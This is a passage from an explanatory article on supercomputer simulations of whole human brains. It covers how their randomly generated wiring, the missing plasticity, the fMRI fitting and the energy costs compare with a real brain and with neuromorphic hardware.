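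A voxel in the Digital Brain is three millimetres wide, and in the cortex it contains about 830,000 model neurons. Two such voxels have about 700 billion possible pairs of neurons between them, but the diffusion scan gives only one estimate for the whole connection between the voxels. The software turns that estimate into a probability and randomly chooses which pairs to connect. Diffusion imaging doesn't show which way signals travel or whether a connection is excitatory, so the modellers have to add rules, such as the Digital Brain's rule that all long-range connections are excitatory.

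By a rough calculation, little of CerebroSim's wiring comes from measurement. The model has about 20,000 voxels, so the scan can provide estimates for at most 400 million connections between them. At four bytes each, these estimates would fit in 1.6 gigabytes. A list of all the connections in a human brain would take about 3 petabytes by the earlier estimate, nearly two million times as much. The model has 100 trillion synapses, so an average of at least 250,000 synapses depend on each number from the scan.

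If Feng and colleagues changed the program's main seed, nearly every synapse would connect to a different neuron, and the new network would match the scan just as well as the old one. Neuroscientists think that lasting memories depend largely on which synapses exist and how strong they are. The Digital Brain may share the broad anatomy of Jianfeng Feng's brain, but it doesn't contain his memories, because its network was chosen at random from all those that fit the scan.

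For the same reason, neither human model meets Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which requires an accurate map of the synapses. A bigger computer can't supply that map, because somebody would have to measure the connections in a real brain.

### Why the human models can't learn

CerebroSim's synapses never change, so they cannot store a record of anything that happens in the simulation. Its activity could still hold some information for a short time, as brain activity may do when people keep a phone number in mind.

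Generating synapses on demand would make it hard to add learning. If repeated activity strengthened a connection, the generator would still produce the original strength the next time the neuron fired, so the program would have to store the change separately. Storing one byte for each of the 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, about 1 per cent of the memory in the nodes that ran the model. But the program would also have to track which change belongs to which synapse and constantly read and update those records, and moving data already limits the simulation.

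Feng and colleagues give a different reason for leaving out plasticity. They don't think there is enough evidence to set the learning rules for a whole human brain. Those rules vary between types of synapse and depend on neuromodulators, which the model also lacks. Using one rule everywhere would let the network change, but there would be little reason to expect it to learn as a person does.

### Identical neurons and no body

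Both human models use versions of the simple leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The Digital Brain adds four kinds of synaptic current, some fast and some slow, but each neuron is still a single point. This may be a larger simplification for humans than for mice. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch scientists found single human neurons can perform more complex calculations than those of other mammals. The scientists used computer models and AI tools, so the result partly depends on how accurate those models are. If it is correct, a simulation that only matched the number of neurons in a human brain would leave out part of what distinguishes human neurons from those of other mammals.

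Wang and Aimone think that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons more computationally demanding to simulate than synapses, though they say they can only speculate about how much computation this would take. Synapses currently take the most computation, which is why so much effort has gone into routing spikes. A model with more elaborate neurons might need different software and perhaps different hardware.

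The human models also have no eyes, muscles or internal organs. Random background input replaces the signals a body would send and keeps the neurons active. Connecting a simulated body would require either models of the sense organs and spinal cord or a network trained to translate between brain and muscles. Such a network could produce realistic walking regardless of what the simulated brain was doing, as in Brunton and colleagues' digital sphinx.

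### Matching a scan is an easy test to pass

The main evidence that the Digital Brain resembles a real one comes from a task in which a person evaluated images while functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, recorded their brain activity. Lu and colleagues then used a method called data assimilation to adjust the model's settings until its activity followed the recording. The correlation between the two was over 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match.

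A correlation of 0.65 means that the model accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in the signal, which is respectable for fMRI because the recordings are noisy. But the team adjusted the settings to fit the recording, so the correlation shows how closely the model can be fitted to brain activity, not whether it could have predicted that activity. Wang and Aimone consider the work an important milestone, but note that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

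Even a much better match would leave the mechanism uncertain. Bossard and colleagues explain that several changes in cells or synapses can each produce the same large-scale signal. Each fMRI measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and several seconds, so a model could have the right average even if every spike were wrong.

CerebroSim has less evidence behind it. Feng and colleagues show the activity of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from four voxels in the touch area of the cortex. In a version meant to represent epilepsy, the neurons fire in more irregular clusters than in the normal version. The difference looks plausible, but it comes from comparing two simulations rather than comparing a simulation with a patient. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of simulations like theirs and fMRI signals.

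A fairer test would be to predict something the modellers hadn't used. For example, researchers could build a model from one person's scans, simulate the magnetic pulse used to measure the perturbational complexity index, and publish the predicted EEG response before testing that person. They could also compare the measured response with a prediction from somebody else's scans to find out whether individual wiring matters. If both predictions were equally accurate, the model would have captured how human brains respond in general, but little about that person's brain.

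For some medical questions, a simpler model may be more useful. Bossard and colleagues argue that models of average activity in groups of neurons can keep important features, such as how quickly certain receptors respond, while using little enough computing power to run many times. Researchers need repeated runs to find which settings fit a patient and which others fit just as well. At its fastest, the Digital Brain needs nearly 11 hours to simulate ten minutes of brain activity, so testing 1,000 settings one after another would take over a year on 14,000 GPUs.

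### Faster and larger runs still to come

No larger brain model seems to have followed CerebroSim by early December 2026, but work on speed has continued. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tackles the time processors lose waiting for each other. In most simulators, every process must receive all the spikes for one step before it starts the next. OACM lets each process run ahead for several steps. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to the moment the spike should have arrived and recalculates its activity. It then sends "anti-spikes" to cancel any spikes the neuron shouldn't have fired. On 174 nodes, this made a model of a marmoset's brain run up to 1.4 times as fast as with the earlier software.

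The next large run may be in Germany, where scientists at the Jülich Research Centre are preparing to try a model of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the JUPITER supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues calculate that their software could build a network of that size on JUPITER. The largest networks they have run had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs. In Japan, RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, has a project to reproduce about 86 billion human neurons on it.

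The JUPITER model would have fewer than a quarter as many neurons as CerebroSim, but it could be a bigger advance. It would be about the size of the human cortex, with around 5,000 synapses per neuron, closer to the density of a real cortex. The software also stores each synapse separately, so a program could in principle change them one at a time. The model's connections still wouldn't come from a measured human connectome.

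Speed matters most when simulating processes that develop slowly. The Digital Brain takes 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fire seven times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fire 30 times, because more spikes mean more messages. An epileptic seizure may last only a minute or two, so a model can reproduce it in a few hours. Learning a skill or developing dementia takes months or years, and simulating just one month would take more than five years at the faster of these speeds. Wang and Aimone therefore want simulations that run much faster than real time, but no model of this size comes close.

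### Megawatts against 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it fairly with a supercomputer, we have to include the time the computer takes:

energy ratio = (computer's power ÷ brain's power) × slowdown

The Digital Brain's 14,012 GPUs would draw about 4.2 megawatts if each used 300 watts, a typical figure for such processors. That is 210,000 times the brain's power. Since the model also takes at least 65 times as long as the brain to produce each second of activity, it would use about 14 million times as much energy. The true ratio is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out cooling and the rest of the computer.

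Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts at full load. If the mouse simulation drew power at the same rate per node, simulating one second of activity in the mouse's cortex would take around 880 million joules, enough to run a human brain for over a year. Extra detail takes a lot of energy, most of it used to calculate explicitly what ions in a real neuron do by themselves.

Neuromorphic chips are designed to reduce the waste and get around the memory wall by copying some of the brain's layout. They store synapse strengths next to the circuits that use them, and most of their circuits do little until a spike arrives. This suits brain simulation because most neurons are silent at any moment.

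The largest neuromorphic machine in 2025 was Darwin Monkey, built by Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China. Its builders report over 2 billion neurons, more than 100 billion synapses and a power draw of about 2,000 watts, which *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes as "household-level power". It has only about 50 synapses per neuron, so it is much further from a primate's brain than its neuron count suggests.

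Matching CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses would take 1,000 such machines, which would need about 2 megawatts, still 100,000 times the power of a brain. But if they ran in real time, as neuromorphic machines are usually designed to do, they would have twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain and use less than a hundredth of the energy per second of simulated activity. Links between the machines would reduce that advantage, because spikes that leave a chip are subject to the same delays as those in an ordinary supercomputer.

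The chips are efficient partly because a simple type of neuron is built into the hardware, so they are less suited to simulating neurons with hundreds of compartments, or chemical signals that spread between cells. According to some theories, such as integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical circuits. The chips wouldn't automatically meet these theories' requirements, because in many designs one circuit computes hundreds of neurons in turn.

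Neuromorphic chips may help most with plasticity. Some, including Intel's Loihi, can adjust a synapse's strength on the chip itself. A large machine of this kind could run a month of learning in a month instead of five years, which would let researchers compare different learning rules in the same network. They would still need measurements from real brains to know which rules to try and how to wire the network at the start.
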